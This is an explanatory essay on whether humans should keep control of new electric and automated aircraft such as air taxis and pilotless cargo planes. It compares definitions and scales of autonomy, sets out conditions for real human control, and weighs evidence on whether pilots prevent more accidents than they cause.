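# Human control and autonomy in new forms of air transport: whether people should stay in control, and how piloted and pilotless aircraft could share it

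## New aircraft and the question of who flies them

Advanced air mobility is the name for new passenger and cargo services that use electric and highly automated aircraft. The best-known example is the air taxi, a small aircraft meant to carry a few people across a city or to an airport. Most air taxis are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Some companies are building eVTOLs with a pilot's seat, and others without one. A third group is fitting automatic systems to ordinary cargo planes so that eventually nobody will have to sit in the cockpit.

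For most of the history of passenger flight, aircraft needed someone at the controls. Having a pilot is now becoming a choice, which raises the questions of whether a person should stay in control and, if so, what that person must be able to do.

### How an airline flight works today

An airliner has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. The captain is normally the pilot in command, who by law has final responsibility for the flight and final authority over it. One pilot flies each leg while the other works the radio, watches the instruments and checks what their colleague is doing. They commonly swap these jobs on the next leg, but the captain stays in command throughout, so the person in command is not always the one flying the aircraft.

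For most of the journey neither pilot steers by hand. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path through the air. It takes its targets from the flight management computer, which stores the route as a list of points and works out the climb, the speeds and the descent. The pilots enter the route before departure, check it, and change it in flight when the weather or a controller requires it. They usually take off by hand, switch the autopilot on soon afterwards, and take over again shortly before touchdown. Many airliners can also land automatically at suitably equipped airports, and crews use this function mainly in fog. The automation carries out a plan that the pilots set up, and they still have to deal with anything the plan left out, such as a failed engine, a sick passenger or a storm across the route.

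Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Controllers in an airport's tower manage the runways and the air close by. Others, at radar screens, manage the climb, cruise and descent, and hand each flight from one controller to the next. They mostly speak to pilots by radio. A controller tells a pilot to turn or descend, the pilot repeats the instruction so that the controller can catch a mistake, and then the pilot carries it out. Text messages have replaced some of the talking, particularly over oceans. Controllers cannot steer the aircraft themselves, so they depend on someone at the other end to understand each instruction and either follow it or explain why that would be unsafe.

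Pilots fly under one of two sets of rules. Under visual flight rules, a pilot stays in weather clear enough to see other aircraft and avoids them mainly by looking out of the window. Under instrument flight rules, a pilot navigates by instruments, may fly through cloud, and follows a route that a controller has approved. In controlled airspace, controllers also keep instrument flights apart from one another. Airliners nearly always fly under instrument rules. Small private aircraft often fly visually, and in some airspace their pilots need not talk to a controller. Even on an instrument flight, pilots must keep a lookout whenever the weather allows it. Both sets of rules therefore rely on someone on board being able to see out, which is one reason pilotless aircraft are hard to fit into the existing system.

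### The new aircraft and who controls them

Most eVTOLs rise on several electrically driven propellers, then speed up until a wing carries their weight. Engineers call the change from hovering to flying on the wing the transition, and it is among the harder things for a new design to demonstrate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, classifies these aircraft as powered-lift. According to the FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page, it has finished updating its regulations so that powered-lift aircraft can operate in US airspace.

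Electric aeroplanes are more conventional, since they use a runway like other aeroplanes. Automated cargo planes are often even older designs. Two of the companies testing them in the United States fit computers, sensors and a ground radio link to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that small freight operators have flown for decades.

There are three ways to control these aircraft. The most familiar is to have a pilot on board, as in a helicopter today. The Californian companies Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation have designed their air taxis this way.

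A remote pilot sits on the ground and can steer one aircraft directly, sending commands and receiving the aircraft's data over a radio or satellite link.

A supervisor also sits on the ground, but the aircraft flies itself. The supervisor watches it and gives high-level commands, such as to divert to another landing site. One supervisor might look after several aircraft. Daleo (2026) reported in *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* that NASA and the air taxi developer Wisk Aero have simulated this.

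An aircraft with nobody on board who can fly it is pilotless under either ground-based arrangement, even if it is carrying passengers. Engineers also grade automation on finer scales. Companies and journalists use these terms more loosely, and may call an aircraft "autonomous" when it has a supervisor, a remote pilot, or a safety pilot who rides along on a test flight to take over if needed.

### Where things stood in December 2026

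Before an airline can put a new kind of aircraft into ordinary service, a regulator has to approve the design as safe to fly, a step called type certification. No eVTOL had received type certification from the FAA by December 2026. Nobody bought a ticket for an eVTOL air taxi that year either, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review in the trade publication Aviation International News. Companies have repeatedly postponed their planned launches. Uber's air taxi division originally expected to start services in 2023. Joby, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their targets to 2025 and 2026.

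Joby and Archer now aim to carry their first US passengers in 2027. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) sets out what each company still has to do. Joby expects FAA pilots to start learning to fly its aircraft by the middle of 2027, then move on to the test flights needed for certification. A Joby executive told investors that such testing typically takes six to 18 months, so it is unlikely to end before the second half of that year. Archer is further behind. It had yet to fly its Midnight aircraft through the transition between vertical and forward flight with a pilot on board, which Joby did in April 2025. Both companies are developing piloted aircraft, and these are problems of building and testing a new design.

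Meanwhile, the US government has begun allowing uncertified aircraft to fly real routes under the FAA's eVTOL Integration Pilot Program (eIPP), which an executive order set in motion in June 2025. In each project, a state or local government works with companies that build or fly the aircraft, and the FAA intends to use what they learn to write rules for advanced air mobility. Flights began in July 2026, and *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the trials should last at least three years. By December, the eight chosen projects covered 28 states by AIN's count, and aircraft were flying routes in about a dozen of them.

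On the opening mission, two electric aeroplanes from Beta Technologies, a Vermont manufacturer, relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. In October, one of Beta's aeroplanes and a Joby eVTOL crossed Tampa Bay side by side in about 20 minutes. AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026) describes the flight as retracing the world's first scheduled airline route. Joby has said that the programme allows paying passengers on its aircraft only once FAA test pilots have begun flying it for certification.

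Three manufacturers have used the programme to test autonomous flight, and they differ in where they put people.

Elroy Air makes the Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off vertically. In late August 2026 the helicopter operator Bristow flew it on logistics demonstrations in Louisiana with nobody on board, the first uncrewed flights of the programme. The aircraft flew out of a controlled airport (Popa, 2026, *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*), so it had to fit in with air traffic control. The role of the person on the ground is less clear. AIN calls the Chaparral autonomous, while AirPro News (2026) titled its report *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight*. Both may be right if the aircraft mostly flew itself and someone could have taken over.

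Joby's test aircraft was an automated Caravan, which is separate from its air taxi and came with its purchase of a company called Xwing. In September 2026 the Caravan crossed the United States from west to east, taxiing, taking off, cruising and landing automatically. A safety pilot sat on board, and an operator on the ground monitored the flights. According to the company's own account, *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), the aircraft covered 3,199 miles without any control input from the safety pilot, and the ground operator was at times 2,323 miles away.

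Reliable Robotics, another Californian company, flew its own automated Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport in New Mexico, with a remote pilot in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot in the aircraft. Of the three manufacturers, only Elroy Air flew with nobody on board, and its aircraft is by far the smallest and carries only cargo.

Wisk wants to go further and carry passengers without a pilot. Its Generation 6 air taxi has no cockpit, and the company plans to have supervisors on the ground. The aircraft first flew in December 2025 at Hollister in California, where it took off vertically, hovered and made stabilised manoeuvres. Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026) describes it as the first autonomous passenger aircraft to become a candidate for US certification.

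Wisk's Generation 6 is a long way from carrying anyone. Wisk opened a landing pad at Hollister in October 2026, and AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes test plans that run to early 2028. Tests start with a helicopter that carries Wisk's sensors and a human pilot, and move on to automatic hovering and harder manoeuvres by the Generation 6. The FAA's draft standards for such landing sites postpone guidance on aircraft with no pilot on board until after further research. In July, Popa's *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (2026) reported that a whistleblower was suing Wisk. The whistleblower's allegation, so far unproven, is that to meet a deadline the company cut software testing that the FAA required.

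Boeing sold Wisk to Archer in a deal that closed on December 1, 2026, and became Archer's largest shareholder in return, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing's Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). Archer now has an air taxi with a pilot's seat and another without one.

China has gone furthest with pilotless passenger flight. EHang makes the EH216-S, a two-seat eVTOL with 16 rotors. The people inside have no controls, and staff on the ground monitor the flight. In *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026), an EHang executive put the number of pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei at more than 5,000. EHang has certificates for the aircraft's design, production and airworthiness, and its joint venture in Hefei has held an operating certificate since 2025.

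Even so, the pilotless Hefei service still could not sell tickets to the public by late summer 2026. 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, a report in China's National Business Daily, found that the site was still in trial operation in mid-July, awaiting final approval. EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, attributed the delay to a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light sport aircraft and not directly connected with EHang. Regulators have since been more cautious about low-altitude flying in general, as Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also reported. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the delay indefinite.

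### The two positions

Pilots' associations want a human to remain the final authority over a flight. They include the Air Line Pilots Association, a union for airline pilots in the United States and Canada, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations. Their members use automation every working day and do not want to give it up, but they want it to assist a trained pilot who can overrule it. They have also campaigned against plans to cut airline crews from two pilots to one. On this view, each flight of the new aircraft would need a qualified person with real power over it, and an empty cockpit would count as the loss of a safeguard until someone proves otherwise.

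Developers of pilotless aircraft believe that taking people out of direct control will make flying safer. They want the machine to fly the same way every time, while people design and test the system, plan the flights and monitor them from the ground. Wisk has designed its air taxi this way from the start, without a pilot's seat. Hu told investors in August 2026 that low-altitude travel would still become pilotless despite the current delays. Yet Wisk and EHang both keep people on the ground to watch over flights, so they disagree with the pilots' associations largely about what those people must be able to do and whether their decisions should override the machine's.

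## What it means to be in control of an aircraft

A company can truthfully say both that its aircraft is autonomous and that a person is in control of it, depending on what it means by "autonomous" and "in control". Regulators, manufacturers and journalists use these terms differently, and one trade association has used "autonomous" in two incompatible ways.

### Automation, autonomy, control, authority and responsibility

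Automation is a machine doing work that a person would otherwise have to do. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, adds in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that the work is typically repetitive. For example, an autopilot can hold an airliner at 35,000 feet.

EASA's glossary defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or the conditions it is meant to work in without outside intervention, control or oversight. An autopilot is not autonomous by this definition, because it holds the altitude the pilots chose. Neither is an air taxi that flies itself to a landing site a person picked. EASA therefore uses the term "advanced automation" rather than "autonomy" for the most automated systems, meaning those that work without human intervention under specified conditions.

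*A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, a NASA paper by Idris, Dao and colleagues, measures a system's independence from people separately from its independence from the central air traffic service. A private pilot flying visually in uncontrolled airspace depends very little on air traffic control and may have no automation at all. A self-flying air taxi might need nothing from its supervisor but still have to wait for a controller's permission to take off.

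Control is the power to make the aircraft do what you want. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, defines the verb "to pilot" more narrowly, as manipulating the flight controls. That definition is of limited use here, because airline pilots don't touch the flight controls for most of a journey. A captain who is watching the autopilot is still in control, provided they could switch it off and fly the aircraft themselves. Control also has parts. No pilot controls all of them, and someone may control the route but not the engines.

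Authority is the right to decide. EASA defines it as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from anyone else in the operation, and "anyone else" can include a machine. By this definition an autopilot has a little authority, since it corrects for gusts without the pilot's approval. The pilot in command has authority in a stronger, legal sense. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the view of the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", along with its warning against rules that might seem to grant operational authority to AI. The association probably means larger decisions, such as whether to land, because a literal reading would deny machines both kinds of authority and rule out things airliners already do.

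Responsibility means having to answer for what happened. It falls on people and organisations, sometimes on someone who had no control at the time. In *Automation and the Changing Role of the Pilot* (2022), a paper for ICAO's assembly, Canada and Japan ask whether an aircraft flying with no direct human supervision would still have a pilot "in command", and who would be liable if it failed. Canada answers that a person must always be responsible for the safety of a flight, though that person might not be called a pilot.

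On a long flight, automation, control, command and responsibility are often divided. While the captain sleeps in the crew bunk, the autopilot provides the automation, the pilots in the cockpit have control, and the captain normally remains in command and responsible for the flight. A hijacker has control but no authority. A remote pilot whose radio link has just failed still has authority but can no longer control the aircraft.

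### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A person who oversees a machine follows what it does, judges whether that is acceptable, and can intervene if it is not. A passenger watching the moving map on the seatback screen is monitoring the flight but not overseeing it.

Engineers describe a person's role in overseeing an automated system in terms of a loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, chooses a response, acts, and senses again. Someone is in the loop if the cycle cannot continue without them, as when a computer waits for approval before each change of course. Someone is on the loop if the cycle runs by itself while they watch and can intervene. *Metropolitan Airspace Strategy* (2023), from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade association of American manufacturers, distinguishes three roles. A human within the loop is always in direct control of the automation. A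 human on the loop actively monitors it and can take full control when they want to. A human over the loop monitors passively and relies on the automation to alert them if help is needed.

Someone supervising several self-flying aircraft will probably be over the loop for most of the day. This is a weaker position than being on the loop, because the automation has to detect a problem before the person can. If the automation fails without detecting the failure, it will not alert the supervisor.

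"In command" has two meanings. In aviation law, it refers to the pilot in command. European guidelines on AI ethics use "human in command" more loosely, for the ability to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide whether, when and how to use it. An airline manager who grounds a fleet of air taxis because of a software fault is in command in this looser sense, but has no influence over a particular landing.

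EASA (2026) warned in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asked regulators to check whether the expected human role is realistic, both in normal operations and when something goes wrong.

### Rival definitions of an autonomous aircraft

Regulators most often quote ICAO's definition, which counts an unmanned aircraft as autonomous if no pilot can intervene in how the flight is managed. According to *autonomous aircraft*, an entry in the glossary of ANAC, Brazil's aviation authority, the definition comes from a 2011 ICAO circular on unmanned aircraft that excluded fully autonomous operations, so ICAO was defining a category it did not yet intend to regulate.

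Under this definition, hardly any of the aircraft that companies call autonomous qualify. ICAO would not count Joby's automated Caravan, because its safety pilot could have taken over, or Wisk's air taxi, because its supervisors will be able to divert it.

The definition also covers aircraft that nobody wants to call autonomous, as Jay Shively pointed out, writing for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft. ICAO's manual also defined an autonomous operation as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without pilot intervention. When a drone loses its radio link, its pilot cannot intervene, and it typically follows a programmed procedure, such as flying home and landing. Under ICAO's wording, the drone therefore becomes autonomous when the link drops. The manual excluded autonomous aircraft and their operations, so it technically excluded lost links, even though six of its chapters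 discussed them.

Shively (2017), in *Autonomy and Automation*, proposed defining the terms by predictability. A system that follows pre-set rules, and always gives the same output for the same input, is automated whether or not a pilot can intervene. A system whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict is autonomous if the pilot cannot intervene, and "human/autonomy teaming" if the pilot can. The drone flying home is still automated by these definitions, which seems right.

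Machine learning makes Shively's distinction harder to apply. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only learned systems that the developer freezes before approval. A frozen neural network can give the same output for the same input every time, so it is deterministic in one sense and meets half of Shively's test for automation. It fails the other half because it does not follow rules that a programmer wrote down, and engineers may be unable to predict how it will respond to a picture of a runway it has never seen.

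The standards body ASTM International, quoted in *Autonomous Operations Basics*, defines an autonomous entity as one with the ability and authority to work out a new course of action by itself when it has no plan to follow. This is closer to what people usually mean when they call a person autonomous. It would exclude an aircraft that only picks from a list of diversion airports that engineers loaded before take-off.

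Other definitions are much less strict. A working paper presented to the ICAO assembly describes a fully autonomous aircraft as one that has a mission to carry out and that no human actively operates during the flight. The Caravan could qualify, and so could a supervised air taxi, since its supervisor would not be operating it in the ordinary sense. ICAO documents can therefore support opposite answers about whether the same flight is autonomous.

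The AIA has been inconsistent in a similar way. In its 2023 strategy, it reserved "autonomous" for systems that decide their own course of tasks "without the possibility of operator intervention", and classed less independent ones as "automatic" or "autonomic". Yet through its task force on autonomy, the AIA treats autonomous aviation as a spectrum of capabilities and sees no fundamental technical obstacle to one remote operator supervising several autonomous aircraft. It even says that functions a pilot on board cannot disable are "rightly called 'autonomy'", which would mean that people have been flying on partly autonomous aircraft for years, since the newest airliners already have such functions.

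Journalists add to the confusion between remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. AIN's *International Skies Open Wider with ICAO's Latest Drone Regulations* (2024) covered ICAO's new international standards for remotely piloted aircraft, which include licences for the people who fly them, but its picture caption called the standards a framework for "autonomous aircraft".

None of these definitions of autonomy is simply wrong, but each suits a particular purpose. A regulator writing licensing rules needs to know whether a pilot can intervene, while an engineer testing software cares more about whether its behaviour is predictable. Marketing departments like the word "autonomous" because it sounds advanced. A claim that an aircraft is autonomous is therefore informative about control only if it is clear who could have intervened, in what, and how.

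### Scales of automation

The best-known attempt to put automation on a scale came from work on undersea vehicles. A cable or an acoustic signal connected these machines to an operator on the surface, who could not always see well or react quickly, so engineers had to decide how much to leave to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, which later writers reworded slightly:

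1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then tells the person.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
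10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The scale measures several different things. Moving from level 2 to level 4 changes how much help the person gets with a choice, while moving from level 7 to level 9 changes only what the person finds out afterwards. The scale is also poorly suited to describing a machine that gathers information very well but never suggests anything.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, whereas previously there was one setting for the whole task. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them the new task of coordinating with the machine.

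In a hypothetical flight, an automated cargo plane is crossing New Mexico with nobody on board while a supervisor watches from an office. An hour after take-off, there are thunderstorms ahead. The plane's sensors and a weather service supply nearly all the information. The computer calculates that the storms will reach the route in 20 minutes and that there is enough fuel to go round them. It then displays three choices on the supervisor's screen: pass to the north, pass to the south, or turn back. The supervisor checks with air traffic control and chooses the southern route. The plane turns, adjusts its power and flies the new path without further help.

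On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the decision was at level 3, since the computer narrowed the options and a person chose among them. The flying was close to the top of the scale, because the supervisor did none of it and perhaps could not have. A company could therefore truthfully tell investors that the plane was highly automated and tell a pilots' union that a person made the important decision.

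The collision warning system on an airliner divides the work between pilot and computer in nearly the opposite way to the cargo plane. The computer works out whether the aircraft should climb or descend to avoid another one, and on most airliners a pilot then has to move the controls by hand. An overall score could still rate the two aircraft about the same.

If the cargo plane loses its link shortly before landing, it follows a programmed procedure and lands by itself. For those few minutes nobody can choose anything, so the decision has moved from level 3 to the top of the scale, although the aircraft hasn't changed. Shively pointed out more generally that a drone may navigate automatically in cruise while its pilot flies the take-off and landing, and that its radio calls may be manual throughout. Shively therefore called one label for the whole aircraft "imprecise and misleading". The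 AIA task force also prefers to assess aircraft function by function, although it uses "autonomous" loosely.

How well people cope with automation depends partly on which stage of a task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people carried out a simulated control task with different stages automated, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the action helped them most while everything worked, but it also made them worse at recovering after a failure. So even a supervisor who keeps every important decision can be less able to recover from a failure if the flying is automated. However, this was a laboratory simulation that didn't involve aircraft, and Jamieson and Skraaning have argued that models built on these levels and stages may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The stages are useful for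 describing how people and automation divide the work, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well that division will work.

### EASA's levels

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority the person keeps. In its 2024 paper, AI meant systems with a machine-learned part, so an autopilot built entirely from hand-written rules has no EASA AI level, however much of the flying it does. The table combines the 2024 paper with EASA's later wording for level 0.

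| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Helps the person take in and interpret information | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Suggests a decision, such as a radio frequency | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
| 2A | Acts, and makes some decisions, such as continuing an automatic landing | Can check every decision and override any of them |
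| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks, as a virtual co-pilot would | Monitors actively and can intervene in every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Oversees, and can override selected decisions when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Is not involved |

The biggest change comes between levels 2B and 3A. At level 2, the person can intervene in anything the system does. At 3A, they can override it only after an alert, and only where safety or security requires it. EASA's example is an operator who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight when an alarm goes off. EASA also wrote that the person stays accountable throughout level 2, but that accountability would need fresh thought at level 3.

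In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which covers level 3 for the first time. EASA (2026) said in its announcement that the person using a level 3 system may be "remotely present, or not present during the operation". The draft is guidance without legal force, but EASA intends to use it in preparing its AI rules.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the draft, describes two kinds of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, a separate technical system, built to imitate an attentive human, does the monitoring. Both are meant to satisfy the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. It is hard to see how a machine that checks another machine amounts to human oversight, unless the humans are the people who designed the checker. Such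 a machine might still be a good safety device. Redundant computers already check one another on airliners, and this is widely accepted.

EASA's level reflects the most the system can do. It doesn't change during a flight, because EASA uses it to decide how much evidence a developer must supply. That is sensible for certification, where the most demanding case should set the standard, but the level is little help in working out who is in control at any given moment.

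The same level number also means different things on different scales, so "a level 3 aircraft" is ambiguous. At EASA's level 3, the machine has full authority to decide and act. On the six-level scale (0 to 5) that Canada and Japan attached to their paper, level 3 means that the crew monitors what the automation does. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 3 leaves the choice entirely to the person.

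### Three hard cases

Joby's safety pilot made no control input during the Caravan's crossing of the United States. On the account given above, the safety pilot was still in control if they could have taken over at any point, because control is a power that people keep even when they have no reason to use it. Nobody piloted the aircraft by ICAO's definition of "to pilot", but the same is true of an airliner in cruise.

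The flight showed that the automation could complete the trip without help. It could not show that the trip would have been as safe with an empty cockpit, because a safety pilot was aboard on every leg in case one was needed. One smooth crossing is very little evidence of how the automation would handle rare emergencies, which are the reason for carrying a safety pilot.

The supervisor of a self-flying air taxi may be able to choose a landing site but have no way of steering. Such a supervisor controls where the aircraft goes but not how it gets there. That is enough if a passenger has a heart attack, because the right response is to land near a hospital, but choosing a landing site does not help if the flight control software starts to misread the aircraft's speed. A captain who orders a diversion can also switch off the autopilot if it malfunctions and fly the aircraft by hand.

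An air traffic controller is in some ways worse placed than the supervisor, since a controller can only ask pilots to act, but controllers still influence safety. How much the supervisor's inability to steer matters depends on how often the flying itself goes wrong, and whether a person at the controls would have prevented an accident in those cases.

A supervisor can have an override button and still have too little time to prevent an accident. For example, an air taxi might be descending onto a rooftop pad at two metres a second when, ten metres below it, someone walks onto the pad and the aircraft's sensors miss them. The supervisor has a button that stops the descent, but the aircraft will land in five seconds. The video might take half a second to arrive. The supervisor might then need one and a half seconds to look at the right screen, two and a half to understand what they are seeing,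 and half a second to press the button. The signal back might take another half second, and the aircraft might need one second to stop descending. These figures are made up but not unrealistic, and they total six and a half seconds, which is one and a half seconds too long.

The supervisor has full authority to stop the landing and a working button to do it with, but too little time to prevent the accident. If the person had walked onto the pad when the aircraft was 30 metres up, the supervisor would have had 15 seconds to act and would have been in control. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, a person has a limited time to veto the computer's action, but the definition doesn't specify how long. If that time is too short to use, level 6 becomes level 7, in which the computer acts and then informs the person.

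### Five conditions for real control

A person has real control over part of a flight if they have the information to see that something needs doing, enough time to do it, the competence to choose well, the means to carry out the choice, and the authority to make it. All five are necessary, so the supervisor above the rooftop, who lacked only time, did not have real control.

To be in control, a person needs information in a form they can use. A pilot on board can feel a vibration or smell smoke, whereas a supervisor knows only what the sensors pick up and the screen displays. But the supervisor may have a better picture of the weather 50 miles ahead.

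To control an aircraft, a person needs enough time for everything that must happen between the first sign of trouble and the aircraft's response, so an alert gives them control only if it arrives early enough. Designers can increase or reduce this time. For example, an aircraft that can hover safely gives its supervisor longer to think than one that has to keep moving.

Competence means knowing what to do in the situation that has arisen. Canada and Japan expect hand-eye coordination to matter less for future pilots, who will need more training in managing systems, making decisions and handling failures. They add that traditional aviation knowledge will remain critical when problems arise. That will pose a difficulty for companies that hope to save money by recruiting supervisors who have never flown.

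The means of control are the levers, buttons and radio links that turn a decision into a change in what the aircraft does. For anyone on the ground, they include the link that ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms* defines as the data connection between the aircraft and the remote station "for the purposes of managing the flight". Under the definition in the AIA's strategy, a remote supervisor can override the automation only while this link is active. If the link is lost, the supervisor can no longer control the aircraft, even if they are still in charge under the company's manual.

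Someone who has everything else needed to control an aircraft still needs authority. A supervisor who must phone a manager before diverting an aircraft does not fully control where it lands, and the call also uses up some of the available time.

EASA's conference paper has a similar list of requirements for a workable human role: training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Most of these fit under the conditions above, with training as part of competence and alerting as part of information. Responsibility is not a condition of control, because making someone responsible adds nothing to what they can do. A company could make a supervisor responsible for 50 aircraft and give them no practical way of saving any. Moral philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" are partly worried about such arrangements.

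I don't think the conditions unfairly favour pilots, though a developer might complain that they do. Pilots on board fail them too.

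## Whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause

A pilot with real control of an aircraft can use it to save a flight or to wreck one. People who want to keep a human in command believe that pilots save far more flights than they wreck. Their argument runs like this:

1. Situations arise in flight that the aircraft's designers did not foresee.
2. People handle those situations better than machines do.
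3. By doing so, people prevent more accidents than they cause through their own errors.
4. Therefore, taking people out of control would make flying less safe.

Almost everyone agrees that designers overlook some problems. The two sides disagree about whether people are still the best remedy, and about how many accidents pilots prevent for each one they cause. Prevented accidents are hard to count because they usually leave no record.

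### The case for removing the pilot

Developers of pilotless aircraft often start from the claim that human error accounts for 80% of accidents. Wisk, for example, attributes 80% of general aviation accidents to human error. General aviation covers private flying, flight training and most other civil flying outside the airlines. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) write that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents more broadly.

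If human error is behind four accidents in five, a machine that never made those errors could prevent most accidents without being better than a pilot at anything else. Wisk accepts that pilots are very well trained, but points out that stress and complicated systems still lead them into mistakes. It therefore wants reliable automation to fly, navigate and communicate. It plans to combine familiar parts, such as autopilots and precision navigation, with software that follows set procedures, so that engineers can predict what the aircraft will do. Uber went further in its early plans for air taxis, which Holbrook and colleagues quote. It thought that reaching "the safest possible operational state" meant getting to full autonomy as quickly as possible.

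This view has other support besides the 80% figure. After an accident caused by a pilot's mistake, airlines can retrain their pilots, but some pilot will probably make the same mistake again. Engineers can correct a software fault in every aircraft of that type, although until they do, every one of those aircraft has it. Pilots also fall ill, fall asleep and, very rarely, crash on purpose. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey in which European airline pilots reported noticing a colleague in a state of subtle incapacitation about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary exhaustion, but exhaustion is still a problem that computers don't have.

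The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Wisk's version comes from general aviation, where many pilots are amateurs flying alone in simple aircraft, whereas air taxi pilots will be professionals. Many accidents in which error "plays a part" also have other causes. A pilot who reacts badly to a failed instrument has made an error, but the instrument would have failed without the pilot, and something would still have had to deal with it. Removing the pilot also leaves other people who can make mistakes, including programmers, mechanics and ground supervisors.

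The biggest problem is that the figure leaves out prevented accidents. Suppose an airline has ten accidents, eight of them due to pilot error, and its pilots prevented another hundred. Without the pilots, and with nothing to replace them, the airline would have had 102 accidents. If the pilots had prevented only three, the airline would have had five accidents without them. Pilot error accounts for 80% of the actual accidents in both cases, so we can't tell from the percentage whether the pilots made the airline safer.

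### The accidents that did not happen

Holbrook and colleagues explain this gap with a story from the Second World War. Allied analysts plotted the bullet holes on aircraft that had returned from enemy territory, and at first assumed that the places with the most holes needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not made it home. Aviation safety has a similar blind spot in reverse, because its analysts study the flights that went wrong and mostly ignore those that ended safely.

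Accident files leave out nearly all flights. Holbrook and colleagues put a passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet at about one in five million per flight. They also cite an industry and government working group that found crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. Crews handle most of these malfunctions smoothly, and those cases don't appear in accident files.

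The NASA team followed Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who argues that things usually go right because people keep adjusting their work to the conditions. On this view, studying only failures is a mistake, because the same habit of adjusting also produces the successes. The team interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers about adjustments they had made, then looked for signs of similar behaviour in recorded flight data. On one landing approach, for example, the crew avoided being too fast at 1,000 feet by resetting their speed early, which a system that records only excessive speeds would have missed.

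Holbrook and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports. Only 12.4% kept fully to the published arrival path, which meant staying within 300 feet of the specified heights and a mile of the route. This is good evidence that real flights deviate from the plan, but much weaker evidence that only a person could have handled the deviations. Holbrook and colleagues say the reasons are unknown, but suggest that some flights may have been avoiding storms. Controllers may also have offered shortcuts, and a machine could probably follow most of those.

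The NASA work shows that pilots do useful things that nobody counts, and that researchers can find some of them. It does not show how many accidents those things prevented. The team wants designers to learn what pilots contribute so that they can build machines that do the same, so the work is not an argument against automation as such. The team's objection to Uber is that any estimate of how safe autonomous aircraft will be is "incomplete and inherently suspect" until someone has learned what pilots contribute.

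### 157,000 interventions for each accident

Members of the NASA team later put a number on the pilots' contribution, in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for the pilots' union's magazine. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets completed about 629,000 flights for every accident. Observers who ride along in airline cockpits have found that pilots manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. The number of flights with an intervention, for each accident, is therefore:

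629,000 × 0.2 = 125,800

Human error contributes to about 80% of accidents, so the number of interventions for each human-error accident is:

125,800 ÷ 0.8 = 157,250

The team concluded that pilots had intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares interventions with accidents, while the argument depends on comparing accidents prevented with accidents caused. Nobody knows how many of the 157,000 interventions were necessary. Some malfunctions would bring an aircraft down if the crew ignored them, but others are trivial, such as the failure of a spare computer on an aircraft that has two more.

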